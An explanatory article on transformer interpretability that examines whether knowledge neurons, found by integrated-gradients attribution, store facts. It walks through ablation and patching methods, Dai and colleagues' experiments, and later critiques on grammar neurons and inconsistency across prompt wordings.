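# Knowledge neurons and induction heads: are they reusable components of language models?

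## What parts of a language model are in question, and what would make one a module?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Training sets the numerical weights in all these parts, and nobody assigns any part a function.

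Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, have reported parts of language models that seem to have a specific function. A knowledge neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward layer that contributes to the model's expression of a particular fact, according to a sensitivity score called knowledge attribution. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If these parts are modules, as a pump is a module of an engine, a finding about one of them on one prompt should carry over to other prompts, and an engineer might correct a wrong fact by changing a few of the model's parameters. Otherwise, each finding may hold only for the prompts and the model that produced it.

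### From prompt to prediction

Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is". A typical tokenizer splits it into five tokens, one per word, and the model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis of transformers on this view. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

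h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Components only add to the stream, so the final vector equals the initial one plus the sum of their contributions. This makes it reasonable to ask how much a single head or neuron pushed the model towards "Dublin".

The prediction comes from the vector at the last position, "is". At the start that vector contains nothing about Ireland, so attention heads have to bring the information over. At every position, each head computes three smaller vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at "is" with the keys at "is" and all earlier positions, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the values and adds a transformed version of it to the stream at "is". If "Ireland" has a weight of 0.7, most of what the head adds comes from that position.

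After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "is" with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Dublin" has the highest probability.

### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. With small constant terms left out, the layer computes

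FF(x) = activation(xK)V

Here x is the residual-stream vector at one position. The matrix K has one column of input weights for each neuron, and V has one row of output weights for each neuron. Multiplying x by a neuron's column gives a single number, which is large when x points in the same direction as the column. The activation function then sets negative results to zero, or close to it. What remains is the neuron's value, m. Finally the layer multiplies each neuron's row of output weights, v, by that value and adds everything up:

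FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret this sum as a lookup. A neuron's input weights are a key, a pattern to match against the text so far. Its output weights are a value, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the strength of the match. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention heads.) A neuron could then literally store a fact, with a key that matches "capital of Ireland" and a value that raises the logit of "Dublin".

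The equation describes the architecture, but reading it as a lookup is an interpretation that needs evidence. Geva and colleagues tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They sampled 160 neurons, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while the upper layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as passages about television shows.

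To interpret a neuron's output weights, the researchers multiplied them by the model's output matrix, which gives a ranking of tokens. In the upper layers, a neuron's top-ranked token matched the actual next word of its strongest trigger passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. One neuron in layer 15 had "each" as its top token, and 68% of its 50 strongest triggers continued with "each". In layers 1 to 10 the match rate was close to zero, perhaps because those layers encode information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode.

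Other results from the same experiments count against the idea that each neuron stores one fact. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron among its strongest triggers alone. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring token differed from the top-scoring token of every one of its neurons. The key-value reading therefore clarifies what it means for a neuron to store something, but leaves open whether any single neuron determines an answer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated design in which a neuron's activation is the product of two matches, though each neuron still has its own output weights.

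### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a component matters for "Dublin", researchers can ablate it, which means replacing its output and running the model again. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of texts, and resample ablation substitutes the component's output on some other text. A sharp fall in the logit of "Dublin" suggests that the component was contributing to it.

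The fall can exaggerate the contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning inside a network. A neuron whose value is close to 5 on every prompt carries no information about Ireland, yet setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike anything they received in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of real information "deletion" and the damage from a misleading replacement "spoofing". To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm.

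The test case was indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, replacing the median component's output with the best constant caused only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By that measure, most of a component's apparent importance under zero ablation is due to spoofing.

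Ablation can also understate a component's importance. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that this compensation hides about 70% of the original effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that later components become active in response to ablation. They argue that some already counteract the ablated component in the intact model, and that ablation merely lifts this opposition. In four models doing a true-or-false task, 68 of the 81 later units they tested changed roughly linearly with the amount of signal removed. Zero, mean and resample ablation each remove a different and uncontrolled amount of signal, so the sizes of their effects are hard to compare.

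Activation patching is more targeted. It copies an internal value from one run of the model into another, and in the form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The capital of Ireland is", and save the internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The capital of Norway is", and record the output.
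3. Run the corrupted prompt again with one component's value replaced by the saved one.

If the third run moves the answer from "Oslo" towards "Dublin", the component carries information about the country. Patching does not pick out components that respond to "capital", or to English prose in general, because both prompts share those features. This is the method's strength, but it also makes results easy to misread, because they concern only the difference between the two prompts.

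The direction of patching also affects which heads look important. Suppose the answer depends on two heads, one bringing the country to the last position and the other bringing the relation, and the corrupted prompt is "The currency of Norway is". Restoring only the country head would give Ireland's currency, and restoring only the relation head would give Norway's capital. Neither gives "Dublin", so both heads look unimportant. Patching either head the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, breaks the answer and shows that both matter. If two redundant heads each bring the country, restoring either one is enough to bring it back, but corrupting only one changes nothing.

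The way researchers corrupt the prompt can also change which parts of the model appear important. Causal tracing, a form of patching used to locate facts, adds random noise to the subject's vectors. When Zhang and Nanda used noise on a factual task in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, they found a clear peak of importance in the feed-forward layers around layer 16. The peak was far less visible when they instead swapped in a different subject, as in the Norway example. It was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, depending on how many adjacent layers they restored at once. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the effects were more concentrated with swapping. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal operation, but they do not dismiss the noise results as illusory.

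Even careful activation patching measures a component's effect while the rest of the network is in one particular state. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot reveal whether a head's effect would survive a change in an earlier head. The effect may still survive. When they changed two connected heads together in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a behaviour), the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat this result as exploratory, and it covers one connection in one small model.

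### Two measures of in-context learning

Claims about induction heads usually concern in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in its prompt to do better on later text, with no change to its weights. Researchers have measured this in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Token-loss difference measures how much better a model predicts late tokens in a context than early ones. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) recorded the loss for every token in 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each and averaged it by position. The token-loss difference is the drop in average loss from the 50th token to the 500th. A drop of 0.4, for instance, means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at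 the 50th.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of prompts a model completes correctly when each prompt includes a few worked examples. For instance, the model should complete "France: Paris. Kenya: Nairobi. Ireland:" with "Dublin".

The two measures can diverge, so a head that matters for one may do little for the other. For example, a model can lower its loss at the 500th token of a news article by repeating names and stock phrases that have already appeared, even if it cannot pick up a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, concluded from their experiments that the measures capture different phenomena and recommended giving them separate names.

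### Five tests of a module

"Module" has no agreed definition for language models. The word bundles together several properties, and it helps to test them one at a time.

| Test | What it requires | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Localised | A few units suffice for the function | Six neurons supply nearly all of the push towards "Dublin" |
| Specific | Changing the units alters only that function | With the six neurons off, the model still gives "Oslo" for Norway |
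| Consistent | The same units serve every phrasing | The same six neurons matter for "Ireland's seat of government is in" |
| Reused | The units serve several tasks | One copying head repeats surnames in a story and variable names in code |
| Universal | The units recur across models and training runs | A model trained from a different random start develops a head that does the same thing |

Barez and colleagues propose measures that fit several of these tests. For localisation, they suggest ablating the chosen units to see how much of the behaviour disappears, then ablating everything else to see how much survives. Both experiments need a comparison with random sets of units of the same size. They report that a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

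Their specificity score is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablation lowers the model's score for Ireland's capital by 3 and its scores for two unrelated facts by 0.5 each, specificity is 3/4. The result depends heavily on the choice of controls. A model may also represent more features of a text than it has neurons, which is called superposition. A single neuron then helps represent several unrelated features, and a short list of controls may miss some of them.

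To measure consistency, they compare the effect of the same intervention across paraphrases. The score is 1 when every phrasing gives the same effect, and 0.5 when one phrasing gives an effect of 2 and another gives 0. They also distinguish a weak claim of universality, that different models arrive at the same kind of computation, from a strong one, that their internal representations also match. The weak claim is the more natural test for single neurons and heads, because units within a layer are numbered arbitrarily and neuron 300 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 300 in another.

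A unit can be both specific and reusable, because specificity concerns its function, the operation it performs, while reuse concerns the tasks the model uses it for. For example, a neuron devoted to Ireland's capital would be highly specific, but the model could still use it to answer a quiz question, translate a text and plan a trip.

A component may pass some of the tests and fail others. A group of neurons could store a fact however it is phrased, yet have no counterpart in any other model. A type of attention head could appear in every model and help with dozens of tasks, but the work could be spread across so many heads that no small group is enough to do it.

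## How is a knowledge neuron found, and what did the first experiments show?

Dai, Dong and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They built on Geva and colleagues' interpretation of the feed-forward layer as a key-value memory, and looked for the neurons that contribute most when a model expresses a relational fact, which is a triple of subject, relation and object such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). Their revised version, published in 2022, used many more facts and different settings, and some of the numbers changed.

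Dai and colleagues used BERT-base-cased, one of a family of models that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, and it can use the words on both sides of the blank. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", they would measure the probability that the model gives to "Dublin". The model has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, which makes 36,864 candidates. They considered each neuron's value only at the position of the blank.

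### The attribution score

Let m be a neuron's value when the model processes the prompt normally, and let P(a) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value a instead. The knowledge attribution score is

Attr = m × ∫₀¹ P′(αm) dα

Here P′ is the slope of P, or how quickly the probability changes as the neuron's value changes. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from zero to its normal value, and the integral averages the slope along the way. In practice, Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 evenly spaced steps:

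Attr ≈ (m/20) × [P′(m/20) + P′(2m/20) + … + P′(m)]

This technique is called integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) developed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to find which parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, influence a network's output. A simpler score would multiply the neuron's value by the slope at that value alone, but this can miss an important neuron.

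Suppose a neuron's normal value is 4, and the probability of "Dublin" rises from 0.30 to 0.70 as the neuron goes from 0 to 4. The curve is S-shaped, steepest in the middle and flat at both ends. The simpler score would be zero because the slope at 4 is zero, even though the neuron adds 0.40 to the probability. With four steps, the slopes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1125, 0.15, 0.1125 and 0, and their average multiplied by 4 gives a score of 0.375. Twenty steps give 0.399. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact value, so the 20 that Dai and colleagues used is at the low end of that range.

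Variants of the score are still in use. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses one in which the neuron's activation can start from a value other than zero.

### Filtering with paraphrases

A neuron can score high on one prompt because it responds to the wording rather than the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore scored every neuron on several prompts that word the same fact differently. On each prompt, they kept the neurons whose score exceeded a fixed fraction of the top score (0.2 in the 2022 version). They then kept only the neurons that passed on most of the prompts.

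This invented example uses four neurons and four prompts about Ireland's capital. The cut-off for each prompt is 0.2 times the highest score in its column.

| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 4 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 3 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
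| Cut-off | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | |

If a neuron has to pass the cut-off on more than half of the prompts, A and B are the knowledge neurons for this fact. C probably responds to something in the wording of prompt 1. B no longer qualifies if either the requirement rises to 80% of the prompts or the cut-off rises to 0.3 times the top score.

The real prompts came from PARAREL, a dataset that Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). It covers 38 relations, with an average of 8.63 wordings for each. The wordings for the relation between a product and its manufacturer include "[X] is produced by [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]". Elazar and colleagues took many of the wordings from earlier datasets, kept the correct paraphrases and added their own. Human annotators checked the paraphrases, with 95.5% agreement. Dai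 and colleagues dropped the relations with fewer than four wordings, which left 34. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) points out that some PARAREL relations have several correct answers. For those relations, a lower probability for the listed answer does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the fact.

Because all the prompts for a fact have the same subject, relation and answer, the filter will also keep a neuron that responds to any mention of Ireland, or one that raises the probability of city names whenever the prompt asks for a capital. Prompts about other countries' capitals, in the same wording, could expose such neurons. An open-source replication of the study, *knowledge neurons*, lists negative examples of this kind among its planned improvements. In terms of the five tests for a module, the method selects neurons for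 consistency across phrasings but not for specificity.

### How many neurons, and where

The two versions of the study differ in both settings and results:

| | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 50 per relation | 27,738 in total |
| Cut-off, as a fraction of the top score | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of prompts on which a neuron must pass | More than 50% | Adjusted to yield two to five neurons on average |
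| Knowledge neurons per fact | 5.99 | 4.13 |
| Effect of setting them to zero | −37% | −29% |
| Effect of doubling them | +46% | +31% |

The average of 4.13 neurons out of 36,864 is not strong evidence that facts are localised, because the method partly determines how small the number is. In the 2022 version, Dai and colleagues adjusted the sharing threshold until the average was between two and five, so they could not have got a result such as 40 neurons per fact. The 2021 version had a fixed sharing threshold and still gave a small number, but a different cut-off would have given a different number. The cut-off is also relative, so the top-scoring neuron on every prompt passes, even if its score is tiny. The importance of the selected neurons is therefore better evidence of localisation than their number.

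Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that upper layers have more patterns based on meaning. It may also result from the score itself, because a neuron near the output can raise the probability of "Dublin" directly, while an earlier neuron's effect depends on what later layers do.

In the 2022 version, two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. So of the four or so knowledge neurons for Ireland's capital, typically at least one is also a knowledge neuron for Norway's. Such a neuron can't be specific to the Irish fact, and it probably contributes something the two facts have in common, such as the idea of a capital.

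Overlap across relations is rare but far above chance. Two random sets of four neurons would share about 0.0005 neurons on average, roughly 200 times less than the observed 0.09, though part of the gap arises because knowledge neurons are concentrated in the top layers. In one example from the 2021 version, neuron 1122 in layer 10 is a knowledge neuron both for the fact that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan and for the fact that the composer Kurt Schwertsik was born in Vienna. Both answers are capital cities, so the neuron may help the model produce city names in general.

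### Suppressing and doubling the neurons

To test whether the neurons affect the model's answers, Dai and colleagues set all of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero. In the 2022 version, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average. When they doubled the neurons' values instead, it rose by 31%. These are relative changes, so if "Dublin" had a probability of 0.60, a 29% fall would lower it to about 0.43, which could easily still be the highest probability of any word.

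That is a large effect for four neurons out of more than 36,000, but it falls well short of what the localisation test requires, since about 70% of the probability remains. As with any zero ablation, the measured fall may overstate or understate the neurons' contribution.

The suppression test is also less independent of the selection than it appears. The formula, as printed, varies one neuron and leaves the others alone. In that case the integral has an exact solution:

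Attr = P(m) − P(0)

The score is the fall in probability when that neuron is set to zero, which in the example above is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If Dai and colleagues computed the score this way, they picked the neurons whose removal lowers the probability most, then removed them together and found that the probability fell. That fall would be almost guaranteed by how they picked the neurons, but its size and the effect on other facts would still be informative.

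Judging by its running time, Dai and colleagues' software probably scales all the neurons in a layer at once and divides the total effect among them, instead of varying each neuron separately. They report 13.3 seconds per fact. With nearly nine prompts per fact, 20 steps and 36,864 neurons, varying each neuron separately would take over six million gradient calculations per fact, or almost half a million per second. Scaling a whole layer at once would take only about 2,000 per fact.

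If so, the scores within a layer add up to the effect of setting the entire layer to zero, and a neuron's score can differ from the effect of setting that neuron alone to zero. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output equals the smaller of two values, 1 and 3. Setting either value to zero has the same effect on the output, but integrated gradients gives all the credit to the value of 1 because it is the smaller one at every step of the scaling. With scores like these, the suppression test repeats the selection less exactly, but it is still a closely related measurement on facts from the same dataset.

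Doubling a neuron's value adds some evidence to the suppression result, but not as much as a separate experiment would. The score covers only values between zero and m, so doubling tests a value outside that range. However, if the probability changes in a straight line as the neuron's value changes, doubling must have an equal and opposite effect to suppression. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024) changed neurons one at a time and found that the output shifted roughly in proportion. This would predict the near-symmetry of −29% and +31%, although the 2021 figures, −37% and +46%, are less symmetrical.

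The effect on other facts is the better test of specificity. In the 2021 version, Dai and colleagues applied the same changes while the model completed prompts about unrelated facts. Suppression lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.39% on average, and doubling lowered it by 0.15%, so the neurons are not simply important for everything BERT does.

The suppression experiment doesn't show that the neurons are specific to one fact, because an unrelated fact is an easy control. For the neurons behind Ireland's capital, Norway's capital would be a much harder test than the official language of the Solomon Islands, and the overlap of 1.23 neurons suggests that suppression would also impair recall of Norway's capital. The open-source replication, which used a slightly different version of BERT, hints at this. Its results were similar overall, but suppression had a somewhat larger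 effect on the supposedly unrelated facts. The write-up suggests that this could be because Dai and colleagues chose only control facts with a different relation. The replication did not, and may even have paired some facts with themselves.

### Activation on web text

Dai and colleagues also checked whether the neurons respond to a fact in ordinary writing. They had used the PARAREL prompts to find the neurons, so for a fair test they collected other sentences through Bing. In the 2021 version, they took ten sentences for each fact that contained both the subject and the object, ten that contained only the subject, and ten chosen at random. The average activation of the knowledge neurons was 0.451 for sentences with both, 0.020 for those with only the subject, and −0.018 for the random ones.

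This shows that the neurons' behaviour carries over to wordings outside the dataset. But the comparison is flawed, because the researchers blanked out the object in sentences with both subject and object, and a random word in sentences with only the subject. They measured activation at the blank, so BERT was predicting "Dublin" in the first case and an arbitrary word in the second. A neuron that activates whenever BERT predicts a city would produce the same pattern without storing anything about Ireland.

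Some sentences address this concern because they contain the same subject and object but don't state the relation. The neurons for Azerbaijan's capital had an average activation of 9.40 on a sentence that began "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan", but 0.54 on "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan". The missing word was "Baku" both times, which suggests that the neurons respond to more than the pair of names. But Dai and colleagues chose these sentences as the most and least activating of the ten, and BERT was probably less likely to predict "Baku" in the second. A better control would compare sentences in which the model gives the answer a similar probability.

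### Updating and erasing facts

If a neuron's output weights store part of a fact, changing those weights should change the fact. To replace an old answer with a new one, say "Dublin" with "Oslo", Dai and colleagues first discarded any neuron that 10% or more of the facts with the same relation had in common. They then modified the output weights, v, of about four of the remaining neurons:

new v = v − t + 8t′

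Here t and t′ are the model's stored vectors for the old answer and the new one. They tried this on ten facts per relation that the model already answered correctly. In 48.5% of cases the model stopped giving the old answer, and in 34.4% the new answer became its top prediction. When they made the same change to randomly chosen neurons, the model stopped giving the old answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the new one.

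Editing four neurons without retraining succeeded about one time in three, which was a notable result in 2021, but it is weaker as evidence that those neurons store the fact. The edit adds a large multiple of the new answer's vector to the neuron's output weights, so editing any neuron that is strongly active on the prompt will push the model towards that answer, whatever the neuron did before. Many random neurons are barely active on a given prompt, and editing them would do little. Comparing knowledge neurons with equally active neurons that had low attribution scores would have shown whether the edits worked because the neurons stored the fact or just because they were active. Rank-one editing, a later method, changes a layer's whole output matrix instead of a few neurons' weights.

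The other study, motivated by concerns about private information, tried to remove a whole relation. For each of four relations, Dai and colleagues zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons identified most often across its facts. They measured the effect using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 28 means the model typically gives the correct answer a probability of 1/28, or 3.6%.

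| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for the erased relation | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The damage is clearly selective, which supports the view that these neurons matter more for one relation than for others. But "erasing" is too strong a word for it. For citizenship, the typical probability of the correct answer fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. For place of birth, it roughly halved, but it started below 0.1%, so BERT had little knowledge to lose. Because the same 20 neurons affect many people's birthplaces or jobs, the result is evidence for neurons that serve a relation, but it provides little evidence about whether any neuron serves a single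 fact.

Dai and colleagues present both editing studies as a proof of concept and leave precise editing to future work. They also note that their main experiments tested only single-word answers in fill-in-the-blank prompts, did not explore how knowledge neurons interact, and left open whether a model can use the same stored knowledge in less direct ways, such as reasoning. Later researchers have used stricter controls and other models to test whether these neurons store facts at all, often with less favourable results.

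## Do the neurons found this way store facts?

A neuron that helps a model produce "Dublin" may store part of a fact about Ireland, or it may do something more general, such as promote the names of cities. Four studies have compared these possibilities more strictly than Dai and colleagues did, and each found a different problem with the idea that knowledge neurons store facts. But most of these problems concern how the neurons are found, and two newer search methods have produced better evidence that single neurons matter.

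### The same search finds neurons for grammar

If knowledge attribution detects stored facts, it should give a different kind of result for something that isn't a fact. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to grammar, using BERT and BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other breaks a single rule. For example, "Carl cures those horses" is paired with "Carl cures that horses". If BERT has learned the rule, it should give "those" a higher probability than "that" when the word before "horses" is blank.

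The main test had 1,000 sentence pairs and 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those". Niu and colleagues put each combination into all 1,000 sentences, so each combination had 1,000 prompts with the same answer in different contexts. They then searched for neurons using Dai and colleagues' 2022 method, with an adjustable sharing threshold.

One neuron stood out for plural words and another for singular ones. Counting from zero, the search selected neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those". It selected neuron 2096 in layer 10 for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". It selected neither neuron for words of the opposite number. The search also isolated neurons about as easily for grammar as for facts. Its final sharing thresholds were between 0.62 and 0.78 for six grammar tests, and between 0.52 and 0.81 for six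 PARAREL relations. The grammar neurons and the fact neurons were both in BERT's top layers.

When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, BERT gave lower probabilities to plural words and higher ones to most singular words. The probabilities of "two", "both" and "several" also fell, although these words had not been used to find the neuron. "Scattered" became less likely too, even though it can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Because "scattered" usually appears with plural nouns, Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

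Suppression also rarely changed BERT's choice. Even in the test where it had the largest effect, BERT preferred the grammatical word in 100% of pairs before suppression and 94.8% afterwards. Niu and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which Dai and colleagues' method for editing facts succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of attempts, depending on the model and dataset.

"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which are tendencies to produce certain tokens alongside certain others. On this account, a neuron might raise the probability of "Dublin" after "capital" and "Ireland" without the model knowing what Ireland's capital is. The paper argues that knowledge should carry over to synonyms and to the reverse statement, that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

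This disagreement is partly about what counts as "knowledge". Geva and colleagues had already found neurons that respond to patterns ranging from a particular last word to the topic of television, so their key-value reading predicts a neuron for plurals. A search that finds grammar neurons on grammar prompts could still find fact neurons on factual prompts.

The small number of flipped choices is also only weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant, because suppression can change the probabilities substantially without changing which word is more likely. Suppose BERT gives "those" a probability of 0.60 and "that" 0.02. If suppression halves the first and doubles the second, "those" is still more likely, at 0.30 to 0.04, but the ratio has fallen from 30 to 7.5.

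The grammar result shows that a high attribution score alone is not a sign of a stored fact, because neurons that clearly don't store facts also get high scores. It also suggests a further test, which is to use a different name for the same thing in the prompt. If a neuron reflects only which tokens occur together, this change should weaken its effect.

### Different wordings, different neurons

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that scored high on most wordings of a fact, which hides how much the results vary from one wording to the next. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured this variation. They searched for knowledge neurons separately for each PARAREL prompt in GPT-2 and in two models from Meta, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then gave each fact a consistency score:

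consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings ÷ neurons found for any wording

Suppose the search finds neurons A and B for one wording, A and C for another, and D and E for a third. One of the five neurons appears more than once, so the consistency is 0.2. A stricter score that counted only neurons found for every wording would be zero here. Chen and colleagues chose the lenient version to allow for errors in the search.

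They classed a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. They used three attribution methods to check that the results did not depend on any one of them. Facts that were inconsistent under all three methods made up 42% of the total in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. These percentages depend on the threshold, and setting it another way gave 53%, 70% and 70%.

The scores themselves are more informative. With Dai and colleagues' method, the inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B had an average consistency of 0.03, and even the consistent ones averaged only 0.16. So for a typical "consistent" fact, about five out of six neurons appeared for just one wording. (Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference between the two groups, but this adds nothing, because they had used the score to form the groups.)

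Next they tried to erase facts by setting the neurons' weights to zero. They erased either the neurons for one wording or the neurons for all the wordings together. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, where the scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better:

| Type of fact | Neurons erased | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated facts preserved | Increase in perplexity |
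|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | All wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | One wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. Erasing all the neurons worked better on the other wordings, but it damaged recall of unrelated facts and more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Even on the original wording, success never exceeded 0.36, so in most cases the model also relied on something other than the erased neurons.

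Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons depend on how a query is worded, not just on the fact it asks for. "The capital of Ireland is" would use one set of neurons, "Ireland's seat of government is in" would use another, and the attention heads would select the right set for each prompt. To test the role of attention, they reduced the attention to the token positions that received the most. The values of that query's knowledge neurons fell, and so did the probability of the answer. The neurons for other wordings and randomly chosen neurons changed little.

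This shows that the neurons depend on attention, but not necessarily that attention selects among them. Reducing the attention would lower a neuron's value even if attention only delivered the information about Ireland to the last position.

The low consistency could also come from a noisy search. Without Dai and colleagues' filter, each additional wording can add neurons that respond only to that wording, which increases the denominator of the consistency score.

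Chen and colleagues' improvement to the method supports this reply. They ranked neurons by their average score across wordings, with a penalty for variation, and erased the highest-scoring ones. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, the success of erasure on other wordings rose from 0.04 to 0.30, while the score for preserving unrelated facts was 0.88 and perplexity increased by only 9%. So even these facts have some neurons that matter across wordings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the neurons are tied only to queries.

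A search can be unstable and still find neurons with real effects, as a study of a different kind of neuron shows. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined neurons that predict whether a model will make up an answer. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, suppressing nine of these neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small drop but a larger one than suppressing random neurons from the same layers caused. However, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets were strongly correlated with neurons the search had left out, and repeating the search on resampled data gave only partly overlapping sets. The search used sparse regression, which tends to choose arbitrarily among correlated neurons. Attribution works differently, but it too may pick one of several similar neurons on one prompt and another on the next.

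### Selective neurons in untrained models

A model learns facts during training, so neurons that store facts should develop during training too. Ariyama (2024) looked for this in *On the Formation of Knowledge Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, a master's thesis written in Japanese at Tohoku University. The thesis used copies of two sets of models saved at many stages of training. These were MultiBERTs, which are reproductions of BERT, and Pythia, a family of models that continue a text.

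The experiment used single words instead of relational facts. One prompt for "cat" was "A kitten will grow and become a ___". The experiment covered 4,207 words for MultiBERTs and 1,406 for Pythia, with at least four prompts per word. To be selected for a word, a neuron had to score at least 0.2 times the top score on at least half of that word's prompts. Ariyama then suppressed the selected neurons to test whether the probability of that word fell while the probabilities of other words in their own prompts stayed the same.

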